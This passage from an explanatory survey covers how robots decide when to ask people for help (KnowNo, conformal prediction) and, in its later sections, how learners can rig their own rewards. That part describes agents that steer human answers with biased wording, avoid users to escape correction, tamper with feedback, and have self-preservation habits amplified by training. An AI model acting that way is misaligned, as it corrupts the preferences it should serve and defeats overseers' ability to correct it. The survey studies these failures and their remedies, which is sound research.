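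Finally, the robot can show people what it has inferred. An EgoAsk participant complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it was. CLIPR's rules are short enough for people to read and correct, and 29 of its 30 participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences. But people may approve a list of rules too readily if it resembles what they have just said, and a change from "after 2 pm" to "after lunch" is easy to overlook.

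Each rule would be easier to check if it came with the person's original words and an example of what the robot would now do, such as refusing to bring coffee at 1 pm. The original words would also help expose invented preferences. When Bose and colleagues let simulated users elaborate on their answers, the questioner trained by reinforcement learning made up earlier statements by those users, and the users accepted them.

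People can easily miss a broken requirement even when every inferred preference is correct. Zheng and colleagues suggest that software check requirements more carefully in the parts of a task it has asked about, because people are likely to check those parts less. They also suggest showing which requirements the software has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They warn against simply marking a topic as "covered", because this could discourage people from checking it at all.

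## KnowNo: a robot that decides when to ask

CLIPR considers a follow-up question only after the robot's mistakes have lowered its accuracy. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a planner that decides before each action whether to ask. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds several suitable bowls, the robot should ask which one to use, but if there is only one, asking would waste the person's time. The user sets a success rate, such as 85 per cent, and the robot tries to reach it with as few questions as possible.

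### From an instruction to five options

KnowNo gives a language model the instruction, a written description of the scene and a few examples from other scenes. The model writes four different next steps for the robot. The software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then prompts the model for the letter of the correct option and records the probability the model assigns to each letter.

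Whole sentences would be harder to compare, because longer sentences usually have lower probabilities whatever their meaning. Ren and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", where the options varied most in length. The robot asked for help on 79 per cent of tasks when it used letters and on every task when it used whole sentences.

The letter probabilities are still unreliable, since language models can be confident when they are wrong. KnowNo leaves these probabilities unchanged, but measures how low the correct option's probability tends to be and keeps enough options to allow for that.

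### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. It starts from a calibration set of cases with known answers. Ren and colleagues built theirs from 400 scenes with instructions and marked the correct option in each.

The score for each case is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A correct option at 0.7 produces a score of 0.3, and one at 0.1 produces a score of 0.9. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With N cases and a permitted error of ε, the cutoff is the score in position k:

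$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil = \lceil 401 \times 0.85 \rceil = 341$$

Suppose the 341st score is 0.8. The model then gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.2 in 341 of the 400 cases, so in a new case the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If four options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the fifth has a probability near zero, two remain and the robot asks the person to choose. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, with the others near zero, only one option remains and the robot acts without asking.

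The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The robot keeps the correct option if the score falls in the lowest 341 places, which has a probability of 341/401, or just over 85 per cent. If the person always picks that option when asked, the robot chooses the right action at least 85 per cent of the time.

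This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model produces a higher cutoff, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. In the kitchen task described below, Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E. The share of correct plans stayed at 87 per cent, but the robot asked for help in 86 per cent of tasks, up from 67 per cent.

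The 85 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. With the 341st score as the cutoff, nearly half of those sets would give a true rate slightly below 85 per cent. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter cutoff, roughly the 357th score for 400 cases, so that 99 per cent of calibration sets reach the target.

### Plans with several steps

If a robot made three independent choices, each with an 85 per cent chance of being right, it would get all three right only 61 per cent of the time. In practice the choices are not independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

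KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences. It scores each sequence by its weakest step, the one where the correct action had the lowest probability. If the correct actions had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the sequence's score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The robot then uses the same cutoff at every step, and the guarantee applies to the whole plan. But scoring by the weakest step raises the cutoff, so the robot asks more often. Labelling 400 sequences also takes about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for 400 single steps.

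### Tests in simulation and on robots

The main comparison was with a simpler rule, Simple Set, which adds options, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, it would ask in both examples above, because neither 0.5 + 0.3 nor 0.8 alone exceeds it.

A simulated arm moved blocks and bowls around a table in 200 trials for each kind of ambiguity. At a target success rate of 85 per cent, KnowNo asked for help on 18 per cent of tasks when the instruction used unusual names for objects, 69 per cent when positions were vague and 79 per cent when numbers were vague. It came closer to the target overall than the other methods, and at some success levels it needed up to 24 per cent less help than Simple Set. Prompting the model to list the plausible options itself led to success on only 35 per cent of the tasks with vague positions.

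The researchers then tested KnowNo in three physical setups. In one, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which the instruction only partly described. In another, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen. In the third, a two-armed robot followed instructions that were all ambiguous, for example about which arm to use. The two-armed robot asked for help in nine of ten trials and succeeded in nine.

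The researchers compared KnowNo with Simple Set on the food and kitchen tasks. To make the comparison fair, they chose a threshold for Simple Set that gave it the same share of correct plans as KnowNo in simulation.

| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
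| Food, no help | 41% | 38% | – |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | – |

KnowNo asked less often than Simple Set but still asked at least once in 92 per cent of the food-sorting trials. The researchers made up the food preferences and assumed that the person always gave the right answer. The results therefore measure human effort only by the number of requests, as in tests with scripted annotators.

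That number doesn't include the 400 calibration labels. In the kitchen, KnowNo made 14 fewer requests per 100 tasks than Simple Set. If answering a request takes about as long as labelling a calibration case, the robot would have to do nearly 2,900 tasks before KnowNo saved as much time as the labelling took. But without calibration data, someone using Simple Set would not know which threshold gives the success rate they want.

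### Planners that ask fewer needless questions

A help rate does not show whether the robot asked at the right times. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) retested KnowNo with GPT-4 on 200 household instructions, some clear and some ambiguous. They also tested a planner that reasons about the ambiguity first. To prepare this planner, they gave a language model the valid options for each of 400 training tasks and had it explain why those options were valid. When a new instruction arrives, the planner adds the explanations from the three most similar tasks to the prompt.

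| Method | Intended action among the options kept | Asked when the instruction was clear | Wrong or overconfident when acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning without it | 96.5% | 0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came very close to its 85 per cent success target, but it asked for help with half of the clear instructions and often acted when it should have asked. The guarantee allows this because it covers all tasks together. The target permits 30 failures in 200 tasks, and most of those could fall among the 45 tasks where KnowNo acted without asking. The robot could therefore be right far less than 85 per cent of the time when it doesn't ask.

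The version without conformal prediction did best on every measure in the table, but it has no guarantee, and its user cannot set a success rate. Both introspective versions need labelled training tasks in addition to any calibration set, though about 100 or 200 tasks gave most of the benefit.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) instead trains the planner to leave fewer options above the cutoff. It adds a penalty when the correct action and a wrong one are both above the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.2, the correct action has probability 0.5 and the strongest wrong one has 0.3, the penalty is based on the 0.1 by which the wrong action exceeds the cutoff. If the correct action is below 0.2, the penalty is close to zero and ordinary training works on raising that action's probability first.

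One test used a small model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, on multi-step errands in a grid world, with a target of 95 per cent. Before training, the model asked for help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 12.7 per cent of steps, and the added penalty reduced it to 9.7 per cent. The share of errands completed without help rose from 41.2 to 49.8 per cent. Most of the reduction in requests therefore came from teaching the model the task. The penalty made more difference at a target of 85 per cent, where it cut requests from 3.7 to 1.0 per cent of steps.

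Other researchers have changed the scores or applied them to different decisions. *LBAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) combines the language model's scores with an estimate of whether each action is feasible. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model's choices as a robot searches for an object in an unfamiliar place.

### When the robot cannot do what the person wants

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, its movements succeeded only about 86 per cent of the time, and asking the person which object they want does not prevent these failures. They explain most of the gap between correct plans and completed tasks.

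*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) includes the robot's abilities in the calibration. The robot generates ten possible movements, a learned simulator predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results. Another model then scores the descriptions together with "none of the above". If one movement remains after the cutoff, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over by remote control, and the robot later trains on the corrections.

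They also calibrate so that the set contains every suitable option, while KnowNo only requires it to contain one. In one kitchen trial, KnowNo was told to put the soda in "the drawer", although there were two drawers. It kept only an option with the top drawer, so it acted without asking. The person happened to mean the top drawer, and Ren and colleagues describe the result as an example of the language model's bias. If calibration counts both drawers as suitable, the robot is more likely to keep both and ask.

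Their scoring method first lists what the person might mean. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the person's "dominant-hand side", and all ten movements being scored would put it in the right-hand hole. If the model scores the movements directly, it favours the right and overlooks left-handed people. If it first estimates a 10 per cent chance that the person is left-handed, it gives "none of the above" a probability of about 10 per cent.

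With a real arm and 20 ambiguous instructions about putting a cup in a bin, the success rate was 50 per cent for an uncalibrated version, 65 per cent with clarifying questions and 80 per cent after training on corrections. Each gain represents only three more successful trials. People controlled the robot for 6 per cent of the steps, compared with 10 per cent when they watched and chose when to step in. But the researchers counted each question as a single control step, although reading and answering one would probably take longer. They also didn't count the time people spent watching in the other method.

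The guarantee now depends on accurate predictions and descriptions of each movement's result. The researchers recalibrate after training because training changes the robot's movements.

### What the guarantee does not cover

KnowNo's success rate is an average over the mix of situations in its calibration set. Suppose 80 per cent of the calibration cases are clear and 20 per cent are ambiguous, and the robot succeeds on 95 per cent of the clear ones and 45 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Its average is then 85 per cent, which meets an 85 per cent target even though the robot fails on most ambiguous instructions. In a home where half the instructions are ambiguous, its success rate would fall to 70 per cent.

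In Liang and colleagues' tests with new objects and instructions, KnowNo scored 80 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 85 per cent with GPT-4. The shortfall with GPT-3.5 could be chance, since there were only 100 cases. When they used only instructions involving safety, KnowNo with GPT-4 included the intended action in its sets 83 per cent of the time, but 64 per cent of the sets also contained an unsafe action, compared with 7 per cent on the usual mix of instructions. Wang and colleagues' planner stayed above its target in a new grid world with different objects, although its guarantee did not cover that setting.

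A designer could calibrate each kind of situation separately. But in the example above, only 80 of the 400 cases are ambiguous. With so few, the true success rate could easily be 8 points above or below the target, unless the designer used a stricter cutoff and accepted more questions.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the intended action is on the list. The language model may omit it if, for example, the object detector misses the plastic bowl. The correct answer is then "an option not listed here", and the person can name the action only if that option passes the cutoff. If the model gives 0.9 to a listed action and 0.02 to that option, the robot will act without asking. Such failures count towards the permitted 15 per cent, but the error rate could be much higher for instructions that often produce incomplete lists.

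Wrong answers from people add to the permitted error. KnowNo asked for help on 67 per cent of kitchen tasks, so if people chose wrongly one time in ten, the share of correct plans could fall from 87 to about 80 per cent. Ren and colleagues list human error as future work.

### A correct action is not a learned preference

In KnowNo, a person's answer determines one action but doesn't change the language model or the cutoff, so the robot may ask the same question the next day. A robot can meet any target success rate by asking every time. Before training, Wang and colleagues' model asked for help at every step and completed every errand correctly, although it was confident in a wrong action on every problem.

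An action can also count as a success without being the one the person likes best. When the instruction is "bring me a cola", Ren and colleagues accept either Coke or Pepsi, so a robot that always brings Coke to someone who prefers Pepsi would have a perfect score. For plans with several steps and several acceptable actions, their proof assumes that the person chooses the acceptable option that the language model ranks highest. A person who picks a lower-ranked drink because they prefer it breaks that assumption.

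KnowNo asks when the robot is uncertain about its next action, whereas active query selection asks when the answer would reveal more about the reward. For example, someone who chooses the larger bowl may always prefer it or may just have more soup today. Active query selection might ask which is true, but KnowNo wouldn't, because the robot already knows which bowl to use. Ren and colleagues suggest combining KnowNo with active preference learning but did not test this.

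A robot that learned from the answers would have to check its cutoff again, because its scores would change. It could not calibrate on those answers alone, because they would come only from cases in which it had asked. Like ROVED, it would need a random audit that included cases in which it was confident enough to act.

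## When the learner can influence the answers it receives

A badly worded question can bias what a robot learns even if no part of the robot benefits from the bias. The problem is worse when the program that picks the questions scores higher after some answers than others, because training will then favour questions that produce those answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses what can go wrong when a program learns its reward while trying to maximise it. The work is mathematical, with small simulated tests and no real people or robots.

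### Influenceable and riggable learning

In the main example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the first answer from either parent as final. A child who should be a banker can score 10, while one who should be a doctor can score only 1. A child who just wants a high score would therefore rather hear "banker".

A learning process, in this analysis, is a rule that turns the full record of what the learner did and saw into probabilities for the possible reward functions. The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts that the learner cannot change, so that its actions can only help it discover them. Otherwise the process is influenceable. It is also riggable if the learner's behaviour can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. Write h for a complete record, R for a reward function and π for the learner's policy.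 The process is unriggable if the average reward function

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy, from any point in the task. The child's rule can be any of these kinds of learning, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would answer | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Both the same, but the child doesn't know which | None | Uninfluenceable |
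| "Banker" or "doctor" with equal odds, independently | Can change the answer but not the odds | Influenceable but unriggable |
| The mother "banker" and the father "doctor", as the child knows | Decides the answer | Riggable |

Influenceable learning can cause trouble even when it is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if the other side wins. With or without the swap, each reward function has a 50 per cent chance of applying, so the process is unriggable. But the program will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

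With riggable learning, the best-scoring policy can be worse than another policy under every reward function the learner might adopt. Suppose the child knows what each parent will answer, and asking the mother loses one point. The child still asks her, because doing so earns 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father earns only 1. Yet asking the father would have been one point better under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable learning never leads to this kind of sacrifice, and that any riggable process can if its rewards are suitably relabelled.

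### The counterfactual remedy

To explain their remedy, the researchers imagine a program that must maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. The program can write its own function and put it in the envelope. It gains nothing by doing this if it must instead maximise the function that would have been there if nobody had switched the program on. More generally, the designer chooses a default policy, and the program maximises the reward function it would have learned by following that policy, even if it actually follows a different one.

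A small grid experiment tested this with a simulated agent that could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. An ordinary agent that asked neither parent weighted the two careers equally.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Score by its own reward | Score by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent's score |
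|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes moves on a question whose answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer "doctor" would lower its score.

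The remedy depends heavily on the default policy. The mother's answer is correct in this test only because the researchers sent the default agent to her. The program must also predict what would have happened under the default. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the program may ignore a real correction that the person would not have made under the default. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, which is difficult for a household robot whose owner may discover new preferences by watching it work.

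### A robot that scores higher when people answer "fast"

Suppose a robot can ask its owner whether to work fast or carefully, and it adopts the answer as its reward. Fast work can earn 10 if the answer is "fast", and careful work can earn 4 if the answer is "careful". Work of the other kind earns nothing. One wording makes people answer "fast" 80 per cent of the time and another does so 30 per cent of the time, whatever they really want. The learner's expected scores are

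$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 4 = 5.8$$

A learner that maximises the reward it expects to receive will choose the first wording. The process is riggable because the choice of wording changes the average reward function, which is 80 per cent "fast" and 20 per cent "careful" with the first wording, but 30 per cent "fast" and 70 per cent "careful" with the second.

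| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Score the learner expects | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| Value to someone who wants fast work | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Value to someone who wants careful work | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The first wording helps people who want fast work and harms people who want careful work, but the learner chooses it for both. The robot might also avoid asking. If it initially gives both rewards equal weight and predicts the owner will answer "careful", it expects 5 from working fast without asking and only 4 from asking.

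Under the counterfactual remedy, the designer could define the reward as the answer the person would have given to the second wording. The robot would then gain nothing by using the first wording. But the second wording is also biased, and its bias would become part of the reward definition.

Another remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, treats the answer as evidence about a preference that the robot cannot change. In this example, people with different preferences respond alike, so the answer provides no evidence. Suppose instead that half of people want fast work, and that the first wording makes 95 per cent of them and 65 per cent of the others answer "fast". Hearing "fast" then raises the probability that the person wants fast work from 50 to 59 per cent, while hearing "careful" lowers it to 12.5 per cent. Since 80 per cent of people answer "fast", the probability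 averaged over both answers is still 50 per cent. The same is true of any other wording, so the robot cannot choose one that it expects to shift its beliefs in a particular direction.

This works only if the software has an accurate model of how each wording affects people, an effect the usual Bradley–Terry formula leaves out. Everitt and colleagues point out that the learner cannot work out the right model of people's answers from its own data, so a designer has to supply it. A direct learner may also have an incentive to get more information by unpleasant means, such as interrogating the person.

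These examples assume that the wording changes a person's answer but not their preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also models cases in which a system changes what the person values, and argues that existing training methods may encourage questionable influence in those cases.

### Which question choosers have this incentive

A system that chooses questions has an incentive to steer the answers only if they change the reward and training credits the system for that reward. A fixed formula can pick misleading questions, but the answers do not train it to pick more of them. The same is true of a frozen pretrained model, although its earlier training may have left it with a bias. When GPT-4 proposes four quick trots or CLIPR's model calls a snack "healthier", the wrong answer does harm but does not reward the model that caused it.

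| System | What chooses or supplies the question | Does training reward it for a particular answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, CRED, ROVED | A fixed formula or set of rules | No |
| Language-Guided Preference Learning, CLIPR, EgoAsk | A frozen pretrained model | No |
| SPEAR | A formula and a program trained to predict whether the annotator will answer | No, because only whether there is an answer counts |
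| PEBBLE | Clips of the robot's own practice | Not directly |
| A robot trained to ask during a task, using the reward its user states | The robot's policy | Yes |

PEBBLE is the least clear case, because the policy trains on the learned reward and also produces the clips that people compare. But each training step uses the current reward model, and the policy isn't rewarded for how its current clips might change later reward models.

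Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that plan with their current reward function in a grid where the initial reward wrongly favours rocks over diamonds. Meeting the user corrects the reward function. An agent that takes into account how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. PEBBLE resembles the second agent, although Everitt and colleagues did not analyse PEBBLE.

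The incentive would be much clearer in a robot that can ask questions as one of its actions, updates its reward from the answers during the task, and trains on its total score for the task. A language model would have it too if engineers fine-tuned it to write questions and rewarded it for the score a robot reports after acting on the answers. None of the robot systems in earlier sections trains its question chooser this way. The closest example is the chatbot questioner that Bose and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, but their simulated users had preset preferences. If the training score checks responses against those preferences, asking a leading question would not raise that score.

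### Language models that supply the options

In chatbot training, annotators usually compare answers written by the model being trained, so the model's habits affect the comparisons. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested whether this can amplify an unwanted habit. They first trained Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, to respond to requests containing the words "can you" in two ways. About half of its answers were to be helpful and keep mentioning "AI", and the rest were to be poor and not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests, and they used the best and worst answers to each request as a training pair.

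In 41 per cent of the pairs, the winner mentioned "AI" and the loser did not. The reverse happened in 0.1 per cent. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79 per cent of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. Twenty people also chose the best and worst answers to 1,000 requests, and their choices showed the same pattern, with shares of 36 and 1.3 per cent.

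A preference label shows which answer was preferred but not why, so the reward model learned to favour the word "AI" as well as quality. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19 per cent to nearly 100. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, without further training, raised the share from 20 to 60 per cent. Selecting answers this way also amplified nine other habits, including sexist claims, promotion of Nike and expressions of self-preservation.

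Picking the best of 16 raised the share of answers with the word from 11 to 33 per cent when those answers were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when the two kinds were about equally good.

Much of the effect comes from ordinary selection for quality. The share of answers with "AI" rose even when the researchers used outside reward models that penalized the word, because the better answers still contained it. To isolate the effect of the biased comparisons, the researchers used those comparisons to train two other models without the built-in link. The share rose from 10 to 21 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other, so biased comparisons can pass on the tendency to use the word, though much less strongly.

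Three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns did not solve the problem. With one, the share still reached 100 per cent. The other two kept it to 59 and 67 per cent, but the models trained with them improved less, winning 64 and 70 per cent of comparisons with the original model instead of more than 90 per cent. Repeated rounds of new labels largely suppressed the habit by the fifth round, but also reduced quality somewhat.

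Hahm and colleagues show that the source of the options can bias the reward even when nothing rewards the model for changing the annotator's answers. Their model had no such incentive, so the study does not show that a model will learn to steer those answers. They also created the link between the habit and quality themselves, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

The experiments used only text. A PEBBLE robot also supplies the clips that people compare, but it starts with unrewarded exploration rather than a habit that researchers have tied to good performance. A robot test could start with a policy whose successful attempts also pass close to people, and measure whether comparisons make that habit more common. Until someone runs such a test, the percentages for language models are weak evidence about how robots would behave.

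### Separating the chooser from the learner

The most direct way to remove the incentive is to keep the reward that the answers produce out of the question chooser's training. The chooser could be a fixed formula or a frozen model, or it could be trained on how informative its questions are. Engineers can still bring the incentive back by accident if they test both wordings on many users and keep the one after which robots report higher scores. They will then choose the first wording, because the scores are the same as before, 8.8 for the first and 5.8 for the second.

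*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more limited separation for programs that must both act and learn from feedback. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a supervisor rates the other, and only that rating trains the policy.

Suppose a person would rate a plain question 2 and a flattering one −1, but hearing the flattering question adds 5 to their next rating. If the person rates the question the robot has just asked, the flattering question scores 4 and the plain one only 2. With decoupled approval, a robot that flatters half the time adds an average of 2.5 to the ratings of both questions. The plain question then averages 4.5 and the flattering one 1.5, which keeps the correct difference of three points.

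The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where a program collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the program's feedback, so the program could raise its score by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
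| Approval of the action just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the program could not change | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the program learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed. Much of the improvement came from rating each action's long-term value and training the program to consider only the next rating. Decoupling reduced tampering further. The approval ratings came from a network trained on the true reward, so the test did not measure human effort. People may find it hard to rate an action that the program did not take.

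The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. The assumption would fail if a question made people approve of that question in particular.

### Random questions, user requests and logs

Choosing a few wordings at random, as in a random audit of ROVED's labels, only slightly reduces the incentive. If a coin toss picks the wording of one question in five and the learner picks the first wording for the rest, 90 per cent of the questions will still use the first wording. People will then answer "fast" 75 per cent of the time instead of 80.

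The random questions are more useful for detecting the problem. With 25 of them for each wording, the 50-point gap between the answers would have a margin of error of about 24 points, which is small enough to show that the wording matters. If the software learned only from these questions, the learning would be unriggable, because the learner could not affect the result by choosing a wording. But the software would discard four-fifths of the answers, and the learning would still be inaccurate, because 55 per cent of people would answer "fast" whatever they wanted.

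Letting users start conversations lets them raise subjects the robot has avoided. However, EgoAsk's participants found it harder to keep track of what the robot still needed to know when they led the teaching, so user requests work better alongside the robot's questions than in place of them. The robot also should not be able to avoid these requests, or it could protect its current reward by staying away from its owner, like the agent that kept collecting rocks.

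An owner cannot tell from a log of the questions a robot asked that it avoided one. The software could also record the alternatives it considered, their wording and scores, and each decision not to ask. In the example, the owner could then see that the software never chose the second wording. In a system like MAPLE, which considers up to ten candidates at a time, 30 questions could produce 300 entries, so most owners would need a summary or a small sample.

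None of these studies tested such a log. It would not contain answers to the rejected questions, so the software would still need to ask a few of them at random, as MAPLE would. It would also omit any subject that the language model never proposed, so the user would have to raise it.
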